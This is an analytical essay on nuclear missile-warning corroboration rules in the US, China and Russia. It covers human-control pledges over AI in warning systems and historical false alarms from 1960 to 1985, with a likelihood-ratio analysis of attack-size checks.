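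Requiring the same operator to press the button twice prevents accidental releases of a warning, but it is not a corroboration rule because the second press adds no evidence about the missile. An operator who mistakenly believes a missile has been launched will press the button twice.

Dropping the second action presumably saves about a second per report, which matters mainly if an operator has to release many reports quickly. It also removes the safeguard when operators are under the most strain and leaders are most likely to believe a false report. Strategic Command left the decision to the officer on the spot.

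Regional commanders generally also accept less certainty to get faster reports, under a formal policy called "assured" warning, whereas strategic warning has to be "unambiguous". The same infrared satellites serve both purposes, but a control station in Colorado sends regional data over one network and strategic data over another. Similar detections can therefore be held to different standards of proof depending on who will receive the report.

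The standards differ because a false report does far more harm in strategic warning. A programmer could implement either standard, but sensor data can't show which one to use. The strictness of a corroboration rule is a policy choice that commanders have to make before anyone writes the code.

Sharing satellites also has a drawback. Hayes worries that a regional error could now reach the central warning system within seconds. He writes that experts in the 1980s took some comfort from how loosely the regional commands were connected, because a mistake in one would probably stay there. If that has changed, a report released under the lenient regional standard might influence people who need reports that meet the strict one.

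Defining a false report is also difficult. In the 2004 directive, U.S. Strategic Command defined a valid event as any reported event that met its release criteria, and a false report as one that did not meet the criteria "and did not actually occur". Under a literal reading, a report of a missile that never existed was not false if it met the criteria. The 2011 instruction closed this gap by changing "and" to "or". The criteria are secret, but Strategic Command based its definitions on past launches and called them general guidelines, so it did not treat them as a complete test of whether a launch was real.

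### China and the fused verdict

China has published nothing comparable, so foreign analysts infer its rules from its equipment, military textbooks and technical journals. It now has infrared satellites and large warning radars, and Richter and Tom acknowledge that China could require both to confirm an attack. They doubt that it does, partly because of Chinese research on sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate or verdict.

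Richter and Tom argue that dual phenomenology works only if people can tell which sensor reported what. If software merges infrared and radar data into a single high-confidence result, officers cannot easily check whether both sensors agreed or whether one fault affected both. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working if a sensor fails, but Richter and Tom think that officers short of time may rely on the fused result instead of looking for two separate confirmations.

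They give several kinds of evidence:

- Researchers linked to a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, designed a system to make missile detection faster and more automatic by fusing sensor data. Other authors affiliated with the Chinese military used AI models to turn measurements from several sensors into a single output.
- A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI found that their authors worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts.
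- The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, treats rapid response as essential and has very little on false alarms.
- A director at a research academy of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, received praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Journal articles describe what engineers would like to build, which may differ from the rules crews must follow. Some of the fusion research may be meant for missile defence, where software has to classify an incoming object quickly and nobody is deciding whether to retaliate. The praised director may have removed measures that had nothing to do with confirming warnings.

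A writer in the Chinese military's official newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Richter and Tom's view that China prefers technical fixes to political safeguards rests largely on research of this kind. The emphasis on technical fixes could also reflect what engineers write about, since officers who design political safeguards seldom publish them.

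Richter and Tom say that fusion does not prove that China lacks dual phenomenology, and that secrecy makes a confident judgment difficult. They would change their minds if the fused output played only an advisory role, if separate algorithms assessed each type of sensor, or if Chinese leaders discussed false alarms more. They find few of these signs in Chinese publications. Using separate algorithms would be a good compromise for any country, because officers could have the fused estimate and still see whether the infrared and radar assessments agree.

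Two other recent studies are more guarded than Gebara's testimony about a Chinese shift. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has the warning systems, alerted missiles and command structures for a rudimentary version of the posture but does not appear to have adopted it yet. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, thinks China is probably in the process of adopting one. She is uncertain how much verification Chinese leaders will require and lists dual phenomenology among their options. The three accounts do not quite contradict each other, since a country can move toward a posture without having reached it.

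Cheng also quotes the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which allowed a launch before enemy warheads explode only after "truly ascertaining that the enemy has already launched nuclear missiles". This sets a high standard of evidence but gives no method for meeting it, much like the American demand for unambiguous information. The 2020 edition omits the passage. Cheng takes this to mean that China wants the option of a fast response without committing itself to launching before the first explosions.

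She expects Xi Jinping to keep the launch decision to himself, given his concerns about the military's reliability. That would reduce the risk of an officer launching on a false alarm, but Xi would still depend on his officers' account of the sensor evidence.

### Russia when one kind of sensor is missing

Russia has published conditions for using nuclear weapons but not rules for how its crews should confirm a warning. The first condition in both the 2020 and 2024 versions of its nuclear policy is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. The policy does not define "reliable". Shared terms can also mislead, since Russian military experts commonly take the American phrase "launch under attack" to mean a strike after nuclear explosions have been confirmed, while the Pentagon means a launch on warning.

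Russia may not always be able to get two kinds of evidence. In *A Route to Armageddon*, a set of lecture slides, Postol (2022) argues that Russia's warning satellites have serious gaps. The older satellites watched for missiles rising past the edge of the Earth, where they stood out against dark space. It took nine satellites to provide round-the-clock coverage from one group of orbits. Postol lists four newer satellites, launched between 2015 and 2020, and infers from their orbits that they use the same method. For wider coverage, Russia had once also used satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, but Postol estimates that at most one remained there.

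If he is right, Russia would have to rely on radar alone for missiles fired from submarines in much of the ocean. He estimates that radar would give Russian leaders seven to eight minutes' warning of an American Trident attack, and he allots the time needed to respond as follows:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Missiles rise into the radars' view | 1 |
| Radars detect the missiles and estimate the attack's size and direction | 1 |
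| Military and civilian leaders confer | 1–3 |
| Commanders send the launch order and crews authenticate it | 2–4 |
| Missile crews carry out launch procedures | 1–3 |
| Missiles fly a safe distance from their silos | 1 |
| Total | 7–13 |

Only the fastest version fits, and it allows one minute for discussion. A rule requiring satellite confirmation would prevent a launch before impact, because that confirmation would never come.

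Postol's satellite argument is weaker than his timetable. American infrared satellites also use elongated orbits, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the shape of an orbit does not show how a satellite detects missiles. In reply to earlier American analyses, the Russian experts Alexei Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Victor Yesin said that Russia was deploying a new space-based warning system and could detect an attack in time. They expected the full set of satellites by 2020. Russia has launched more since Postol counted four, but it is unclear how complete the coverage is now.

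Radars can be lost too. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, and Ukrainian sources reported an attack on another near Orsk a few days later. The Armavir station does not face the American missile fields, so the damage probably did little to weaken Russia's warning of an ICBM attack. But if a radar is lost, the rule that satellites and radar must agree cannot be met in the directions it covered. Crews would have to either keep the rule anyway or trust satellites alone, and Russia has not said publicly which they would do.

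A state could also treat the damage itself as evidence of an attack. The published Russian policy also allows nuclear use in response to an attack on critical sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, and a warning radar could be such a site. Blair attributed a similar practice to NORAD, which would count the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of attack. Russia did not respond to the 2024 strikes with nuclear weapons, and it knew that Ukraine was attacking many military sites with drones. A fixed rule would also need that context.

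### Perimeter, a rule that waits for explosions

A country that does not trust its warning system can wait until warheads explode, if someone will still be able to retaliate. To preserve that ability, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, and put it into service in 1985. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's strategic missile forces, confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that it existed and was on duty.

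The reported conditions for its use are much less certain. They come mainly from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on the system. In his account, three things had to happen:

1. Soviet leaders switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shocks.
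3. The system lost its communication links with the General Staff, the military's high command.

A small crew in a deep bunker then received authority to launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missile forces.

If this account is accurate, Perimeter is a corroboration rule with a higher standard than dual phenomenology, because it requires evidence that warheads have exploded. The first condition partly accounts for the prior odds, since leaders would presumably switch the system on only if they already thought an attack was likely. A coincidence of faults on an ordinary day would therefore not be enough to trigger it.

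But the other two conditions are not independent. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, even an accidental one, could set off the sensors and cut the links to the General Staff, leaving the crew in the bunker as the only safeguard.

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely, since leaders who knew that retaliation was assured would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. Postol claims that short warning times have forced Russia to set its forces to launch automatically under certain conditions. Short warning times would give Russia a motive to build such a system, but they do not show that it removed the crew. The two accounts may also describe different periods, since Yarynich knew the Soviet system and nobody outside Russia can confirm how it works now.

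### Pledges about human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom see this as a sign that Chinese leaders recognise the need for safeguards against unauthorised use. It doesn't cover the warning that precedes the decision, so a country could keep the pledge and still let software produce the only assessment its leader sees.

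American policy covers more of the process. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. That includes missile warning, but the promise does not specify what the human must do. An officer who reads a fused verdict and passes it on is in the loop, and so is one who compares the infrared and radar data separately.

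Congress also declared, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It gave three examples: the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from commanders, and the need for human action to carry out a president's order. Processing sensor data is not among them. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop.

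There seems to be no official account from 2025 or 2026 of whether or how machine learning helps process American missile warning data. Hayes assumes that AI already supplements the system, but he offers no document to show it. Several analysts in China believe that AI could separate real from false alarms and give leaders more time to decide. None of the public pledges would prevent either country from adopting AI for this purpose or require a second, separately processed assessment, the safeguard that Richter and Tom fear China may lack.

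### Instructions and behaviour

Documents show what commanders wanted crews to do, but they are much less useful for finding out what crews do when the screens show missiles. Strategic Command acknowledges some of this gap in SI 534-16, where it tells the missile warning center to expect no reply from some participants when it polls them during a real event, because they may have more urgent work. The instruction also lets individual site commanders decide whether to drop the two-action release, and no public records show how often they have done so.

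The most useful parts of the written rules are often secret. Strategic Command redacted the ten measures it uses to judge regional warning units' performance, along with what crews should do if both main processing sites fail. The instruction does not fully explain the term "walkers", but Hayes suspects that in such an emergency they would carry information between consoles and look for discrepancies. If he is right, some of the checking depends on a person noticing that two screens disagree, and that kind of doubt would be the hardest to find in a written rule.

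There is also no recent public equivalent of the conference counts that Hart and Goldwater obtained for 1979 and 1980. Hayes reports that a quiet shift at the satellite control station in Colorado may involve six to twenty missiles, while recent wars have sometimes involved hundreds in a day. Crews who see that many real launches may become better at recognising odd ones, but they may also become quicker to accept whatever the system shows them, and the written instruction would be the same in either case.

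Hayes (2026), in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes a separate military instruction from June 2020 that treats nuclear command and control as a system to be tested and assigns a reliability figure to its procedures. That figure might measure how dependably crews carry out an order, but it would not measure how often they would rightly disbelieve a warning that had passed every written check.

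## What exposed each nuclear false alarm

The false alarms show what crews did when their screens displayed an attack, while the written rules show what commanders wanted them to do. Five episodes between 1960 and 1985 left enough of a record to examine, although the Soviet records are thin. The relevant details of each are what the screens showed, which cue revealed the error, whether a computer already had that cue, and whether the later fix worked. A programmer could have turned the crew's doubt into a rule if a computer already had the cue, but this would have been much harder if the cue came from an officer's general knowledge of the world.

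### The moon over Thule, 1960

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) was a chain of three large radar sites. The one at Thule, in Greenland, began initial operations on 1 October 1960. Four days later it set off the highest alarm level at NORAD. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, a declassified history written for the Air Force's Air Defense Command, the rising moon caused the alarm.

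The Thule radars sent out two flat fans of radio energy, one tilted 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. If a missile climbed through both, the computers could estimate its path and predict where it would land. The moon entered the lower fan and then, about 20 minutes later, the upper one. But the computers produced no impact predictions, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false.

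NORAD's displays normally showed predicted impact areas and the time until the next impact, so a program could have withheld the top alarm level until at least one prediction appeared. It could also have used the slow climb as a cue. Planners expected a Soviet missile's entire flight to take only 33 to 46 minutes, and no missile would have spent 20 of them between the two fans.

In popular retellings, officers also reasoned that Moscow would not attack while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for a session of the United Nations. He was there that day, and his visit is the only one of the 1960 cues that no computer had. But Ray does not mention him, and the missing impact predictions Ray describes are enough to explain NORAD's decision. The Khrushchev cue may be genuine, since an officer could easily have thought of it while others looked at the displays, but the evidence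 for it is weaker than for a cue recorded in the command's own history.

The engineers' fix only stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer, and Ray reports that this ended the moon alarms. Then electrical interference at the site began to cause false reports. Investigators traced it to vehicles driving near the radar reflectors and to maintenance test equipment. They fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and moved the test equipment into screened rooms. Next, satellites and their debris set off both fans at Thule and at the second site, in Alaska, until engineers installed another modification in July 1961.

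In 1957 the Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it left out the moon. Thule also lacked the tracking radar meant to reduce false alarms, because its construction only began that October. Engineers made three fixes in about nine months, which is a good record, but each one dealt with a source that had already caused trouble.

### An exercise on live screens, 1979

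On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and in the Pentagon's command center showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning display. Press reports blamed a technician for loading a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion.

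The data came from an exercise, so they were presumably meant to resemble a real attack, and a check for strange-looking data would probably have passed them. The error came to light because the sensors themselves had detected nothing. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that William Odom, a military aide, telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to report an attack, then called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

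The details of that story are shaky. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and he gives first 250 missiles and then 2,200, whereas another National Security Archive posting gives 1,400 as the number on the warning screens. Accounts also conflict on how quickly NORAD doubted the attack. According to that posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an "Attack Was Underway". NORAD officers who briefed Senator Hart a few weeks later told him that almost from the outset they had seen a "very high probability" that the warning was false, though they had an obvious reason to remember it that way. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, but the president was not aboard.

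The cue was again available to the machines, because the sensor data existed separately from the simulated data, but the fix did not use it. NORAD instead built a separate test facility, which the GAO says cost $16 million, so that nobody would need to test software on the live system. It had asked for something similar before the incident and been refused for lack of funds. The new facility was probably the right fix, since it removed the route by which the false data had entered, and the sources record no later American alarm of this kind.

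NORAD never found out exactly what had gone wrong. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault in a device called the Message Generator Recorder. The cause could have been human error, computer error or both. He added that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. The safeguards may have prevented the same failure from recurring, but less than three months after his letter, another false attack appeared on the screens in a different way.

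The Soviet Union had already made the same kind of mistake twice. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) recounts that in January 1978 a radar commander ran his combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The computer reported a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command center cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, another crew's computer processed a calibration trajectory as a real American missile. Both countries kept their accidents as secret as they could, so neither could learn from the other's.

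### Real objects behind a false alarm

Not every false alarm came from false data. The routine conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted, about seven a day, all began because a sensor had detected a real phenomenon or crews had changed a sensor's position or settings. Of the four alarms that went up to a threat assessment conference, one came from the exercise data, one came from the computer fault of 3 June 1980, and two involved real objects.

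On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported a launch and an impact. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon told Odom that a submarine had fired a missile off the Oregon coast. He wrote to Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

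The cue that worked in 1960 would have failed here, because the rocket body alarm came with an impact report. A rule that rejected any alarm without an impact prediction would have stopped the moon alarm but not this one. Engineers had also modified the BMEWS radars in 1961 to ignore satellites, but that evidently did not prevent a falling object from triggering a false alarm at a different radar, built to watch for submarine missiles.

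The other case was the Soviet training launch of March 1980. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that launches from the Kuril Islands were not unusual. This time, the area that one missile might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The GAO judged that false indications like this could happen again, "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions", but it considered the exercise data and the June computer faults preventable.

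### Random 2s, May and June 1980

The computer faults of 1980 are the best documented of the false alarms. They are also the most relevant to automated skepticism, because NORAD tried to automate it between one alarm and the next. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter written the day after the last alarm, describes the sequence of events. Pavel Podvig later compared this account minute by minute with other declassified accounts for his research website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project.

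On 28 May, a display at SAC showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the Pentagon's alternate command center in Maryland showed 9,000. The numbers vanished so quickly that nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

The fault returned on 3 June and lasted about half an hour. Podvig's reconstruction gives roughly this order of events, with times in the Eastern zone:

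| Time | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | |
| 02:27 | | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 02:28 | | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | SAC's display clears at about this time | Crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs | |
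| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 02:39 | Pentagon, soon afterwards: 220 ICBMs, all marked as having already landed | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
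| 02:54 | | NORAD issues its formal "no" |
| 02:58 | | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater put the start a minute later than the other accounts do, and only they mention that SAC telephoned NORAD about the display before sending out the crews. In every account, the sensors gave no warning at any point.

The stray 2s entered only the messages that NORAD sent to the other command posts. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false attack, and its officers could not see what their system was sending out. For the first minutes, the quickest way to compare SAC's false counts with NORAD's correct ones was by telephone.

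But SAC did not need the telephone to become suspicious. Satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts. Brown told Carter that these sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. The boards showed hundreds of missiles in the computer's output and none in the sensor readings, and Brown wrote that duty officers in each incident knew "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false. A few lines of code could have compared the two sources, but nobody had written them by June 1980.

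### Why the crews went to their aircraft anyway

Officers doubted the warning within minutes, but procedures required SAC to respond without waiting for their judgment. In *False Missile Alerts*, a follow-up memo to Carter, Brown (1980) explained that SAC had once kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times but had since kept them on the ground, where a surprise attack could destroy them. So SAC had to raise the bombers' alert status on any warning, he wrote, "however unlikely" the scenario that produced it might look in retrospect. He put the time needed to recognise the false indication at two to three minutes, and SAC alerted its crews within two.

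Brown and the two senators regarded this as prudent, since starting engines is reversible and no bomber left the ground. That argument is reasonable for the first two minutes of 3 June but much less convincing for the later steps. Pacific Command's aircraft took off eleven minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false, because the threat assessment conference triggered the launch. Hart and Goldwater were told that the duty officer had convened that conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig, in his reconstruction for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, calls this explanation "way too generous" and asks why nobody ended the affair much earlier.

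He concludes that the officers gave great weight to a screen of random numbers even though they could see the sensor data that contradicted it. In his view, they were following checklists that had no option for distrusting the machine. This seems largely right about the procedures, though a little hard on the officers. They did distrust the machine but had no approved way to act on that distrust quickly, and a programmed comparison of the counts with the sensor data would have helped them.

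### The software trap that missed

Soon after 3 June, NORAD's engineers changed the computer program to recognise a repeat of the error and raise an alert. Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, calls this a "software trap". Brown also describes an automatic interrupt that was supposed to stop spurious data from going out. NORAD then returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source.

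The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the trap did not catch it in time. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs. Seconds later the Pentagon's showed 6 missiles, and the alternate command center's showed 2,020. Within about two minutes SAC had again sent its crews to start their engines.

Brown wrote only that the modification "did not immediately identify the error", and no published account explains why. Engineers may have built the trap around the exact pattern of 3 June. The 6 on the Pentagon's screen is some evidence for this, because a fault that turned zeros into 2s could not have produced a 6, or the 9,000 of 28 May. But the trap also did not stop SAC's 2,000, which looked just like the earlier errors. The engineers had built it for a fault they had seen three days earlier, in a system they were watching closely, and it failed on its first real test.

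NORAD responded faster that afternoon, giving its formal "no" about three and a half minutes after the first false display, compared with 29 minutes on 3 June. Part of the credit probably belongs to "Voice Tell", a secure telephone connection kept open between the command posts, which officers could use to override false indications from the computers. Brzezinski (1980) described it in a White House fact sheet sent to the Pentagon on 5 June. It also helped that everyone knew the system had been malfunctioning. The GAO lists a threat assessment conference on 6 June, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), which is better evidence because it was written the same day, records that officers contained the alarm below that level.

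The display conference ended four minutes after the alarm began, but SAC kept its crews on alert for another thirteen minutes, apparently until the false numbers stopped appearing.

### What NORAD changed after the trap failed

NORAD immediately switched from the faulty equipment to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, giving up some of the displays it used for detailed attack assessment. Engineers later added the message checks and the new test format, which the GAO expected to prevent a repeat. They also added a cyclic redundancy check, a short code calculated from a message so that the receiving computer can detect corruption. NORAD's commander now had to release each live warning message, and an alarm sounded at NORAD whenever one went out.

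Engineers blamed a single 46-cent integrated circuit, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again under test. The National Security Archive notes that Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside that sentence. The uncertain diagnosis is a good reason to value the checks on outgoing messages above the replacement of the circuit, because the checks would catch corrupted numbers whatever the cause.

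SAC made the change closest to the officers' reasoning. According to Budura's paper, under its new rule SAC would not put its crews on alert until NORAD had reported sufficient confidence in the warning or data had arrived directly from the sensors. Officers had doubted the June alarms because the sensors showed nothing, and under this corroboration rule empty sensors would be enough to keep crews off alert. The rule also shortened SAC's head start in a real attack, which Brown had considered essential only a month before.

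These repairs seem to have worked, judging by the public record. According to the National Security Archive, Blair reported in the early 1990s that warning system failures continued after 1980 but did not set off alert measures. Older weaknesses remained, however. GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, found that the system still used incompatible computers and that its central command center was still waiting for an uninterruptible power supply.

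### Sunlight and Colonel Petrov, 1983

The Soviet Union had accepted its warning satellites for service only in December 1982. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer at their command center south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States. More reports followed over the next few minutes, and the warning rose to "missile attack". Forden and colleagues put the total at five launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

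The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite, the American missile field at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were aligned at that moment. High clouds above the field could therefore have reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors. This is a reconstruction, but it fits a Soviet commission's reported finding that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. Self-tests could not have caught the error, because the light was real and the software was running as written.

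Petrov's reasons are hard to establish because they come mainly from what he said long afterwards. Podvig relies on the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov in 2006. In that account, Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely despite US-Soviet tension, and that a real American attack would involve more than a few missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened. The operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm the launches.

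Many retellings reduce this list to the remark that nobody starts a war with five missiles, which is the only reason Forden and colleagues give. Others add that Soviet ground radars showed nothing. That may have reassured officers further up the chain, but Podvig does not include it among Petrov's reasons. Petrov's center ran only the satellites, while other units ran the radars and reported separately to the command post above his center. The radars also could not have detected missiles until much later in their flight.

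Some of these cues were available to the computer, including the number of launches. It also had the data behind the picture, but its algorithm had already classified those data as a launch. The operators were therefore checking the algorithm's interpretation by eye, not consulting a second sensor. The newness of the system could have gone into a calculation as a higher false alarm rate, if anyone had been willing to estimate one. Petrov's judgment that an attack made no political sense was not in any database.

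Podvig argues persuasively that the danger of the episode has been "somewhat exaggerated". Petrov's center was at the bottom of a chain that ran through the early-warning army and the Air Defense Forces to the General Staff. The alarm seems to have gone up the whole chain automatically, as earlier alarms had, and Petrov's assessment followed it. Podvig finds no evidence that the higher command centers were prepared to judge the attack real, and he thinks they would probably have recognised the error without Petrov. Petrov made the right call and helped others to reach it, but he was not the only safeguard.

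*Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an undated list on the GlobalSecurity website, says that only a subsystem raised the alarm and that no false warning went out to the command posts on the notification list. Podvig's conflicting account looks stronger because Petrov recalled the General Staff calling him for information, which suggests that the alarm had reached them.

The next year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above one point on the equator, to watch the American missile fields from a second angle. Sunlight could not blind both views at once. Engineers also changed the software to filter out such reflections. No repeat is publicly known, but the protection from a second view lasts only as long as the second satellite works.

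### A test flight that flew too high, 1985

Two years later, in September 1985, the Soviet Union tested one of its own missiles on an abnormal path that took it to an altitude of 4,000 kilometres, several times higher than an ICBM normally climbs. The radar site at Balkhash, in Kazakhstan, generated an attack warning. The warning system's command post had an algorithm for recognising the country's own missiles, but it failed.

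The only source for this alarm is a two-sentence entry in the GlobalSecurity list. It omits what the screens showed beyond a warning, who realised the mistake, and what engineers changed. The obvious guess is that the designers wrote the algorithm for normal test flights and this one fell outside its limits. If so, the rule failed when it was needed, because people would also have found an ordinary flight easier to recognise.

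The same list includes a false alarm that a computer corrected without human help. In July 1978 a Soviet radar detected a Chinese test missile heading for a desert in western China, and the computer reported an attack on the Soviet Union. The error arose because programmers, to save memory, had stored a simplified outline of the Soviet border that did not match the real one. After 25 seconds the computer recalculated the impact point and withdrew the warning.

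### The cases side by side

| Alarm | What the screens showed | What exposed the error | Did a machine hold the cue? | Later fix, and whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon echo, 5 October 1960 | Highest alarm level | No impact predictions | Yes | Engineers blocked moon echoes. This held, but interference and satellites caused new false alarms |
| Exercise data, 9 November 1979 | Mass attack; 1,400 missiles in one account | Sensors showed no launches | Yes | NORAD moved testing to a separate site. No known American repeat |
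| Computer fault, 28 May 1980 | 2,020 and 9,000 missiles at different posts | The numbers vanished in seconds | Yes | NORAD began an investigation. The fault returned on 3 June |
| Computer fault, 3 June 1980 | Between 2 and 2,020 missiles | Empty sensor displays, erratic and conflicting counts | Yes | Software trap. It failed on 6 June |
| Computer fault, 6 June 1980 | Between 6 and 2,020 missiles | Empty sensor displays, confirmed by telephone | Yes | Different computer, message checks, new SAC rule. No known repeat |
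| Sunlight on clouds, 26 September 1983 | Five launches | Satellite picture, small number, distrust of a new system | In part | Second viewing angle and filters. No known repeat |
| High test flight, September 1985 | Attack warning | Not recorded | Yes, but the check failed | Not recorded |

The American cases support the view that skepticism can be programmed. In the alarms of 1960, 1979 and June 1980, the decisive evidence was the absence of something that a real attack would have produced, and a computer already had that information. Officers did not need to know anything about Soviet intentions. Reasoning about the enemy clearly played a part only in the Soviet alarm of 1983, and the operators then also had a picture to look at.

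By contrast, the record contains two rules that designers had written in advance for a specific false alarm, the software trap and the algorithm for recognising the country's own missiles, and both failed. But this comparison is biased against the rules, because when a check works, no alarm occurs and nobody writes a history of it. The filter that blocked moon echoes may have prevented hundreds of alarms, but it appears in the record only because of the false alarm that came before it.

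Other gaps come from secrecy and poor record-keeping. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm until 2012. NORAD estimated that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but it kept no record of such incidents before June 1980. Brown advised Carter to pursue the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". Podvig describes the Soviet documentary evidence as virtually nonexistent, although he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

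The seven alarms in the table are also too few to measure how reliable the officers were. Even if all seven were independent tests and officers correctly rejected every one, the record would still be compatible with officers who misjudge a third of false alarms. The three alarms of 1980 shared a cause, so the real evidence is weaker.

In the only known episode of its kind, many crews received the same false signal at once. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig, citing the former officer Valery Yarynich, reports that crews at all but one center recognised the order as a mistake, and that the remaining center put its unit on alert.

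## Judging a warning by the size of the attack it shows

Petrov's reasoning in 1983 relied partly on the number of missiles on his screen, and a programmer could copy that part most easily because every warning system counts missiles. An attack-size check is a plausibility check that compares the number of missiles shown with the number a real attacker would probably send. Podvig made the case for it in Business Insider's *Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer 'saved' the world from nuclear war* (2018): "Nobody attacks anyone with five missiles." The United States had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons at the time, and to prevent retaliation it would have needed a direct hit on each of hundreds of Soviet missile sites. Five missiles could have levelled Moscow, but the Soviet response would have killed most Americans.

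Warning systems have long considered the number of missiles launched. American satellites could help officers tell a test from an attack by the number of launches and their trajectories, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet alarms were graded by size, for example as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch", according to Podvig. An attack-size check would go further and reject a warning if the attack looked too small.

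### The argument as a likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a size check compares how often real attacks and false alarms would show the displayed number of missiles. That number is known for seven false alarms. Three of them never showed more than five missiles: the falling rocket body of October 1979, Petrov's alarm, and the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. The other four reached a thousand or more. So about 43% of false alarms show five or fewer missiles, though seven cases give only a rough estimate.

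There are no real attacks to count, so the share of real attacks that would show so few missiles has to be a guess. If it is 1%, the likelihood ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.43, and a display of five missiles divides the odds of an attack by about 43. In the earlier crisis example, two agreeing sensors with a 2% common cause gave an 82% chance of an attack. If they show only five missiles, that chance falls to 10%. If the guess is 10% instead of 1%, the chance falls only to 52%.

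A large number of missiles on the screen is much weaker evidence of a real attack than a small number is of a false alarm. If 99% of real attacks and 57% of false alarms show large numbers, the likelihood ratio is only 1.7, so a warning of 2,000 missiles should hardly raise anyone's confidence that the attack is real.

That last figure depends on which false alarms one counts. American officers held 147 conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980 on detections that might have threatened North America. If only the three computer alarms that led to conferences showed large numbers, then large numbers appear in about 2% of false alarms and the ratio is nearly 50. The higher ratio applies in the first moments of an alarm, before crews have ruled out glints and routine launches. After that, most of the remaining false alarms are unusual, and a ratio of 1.7 is more accurate.

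### The check applied to past alarms

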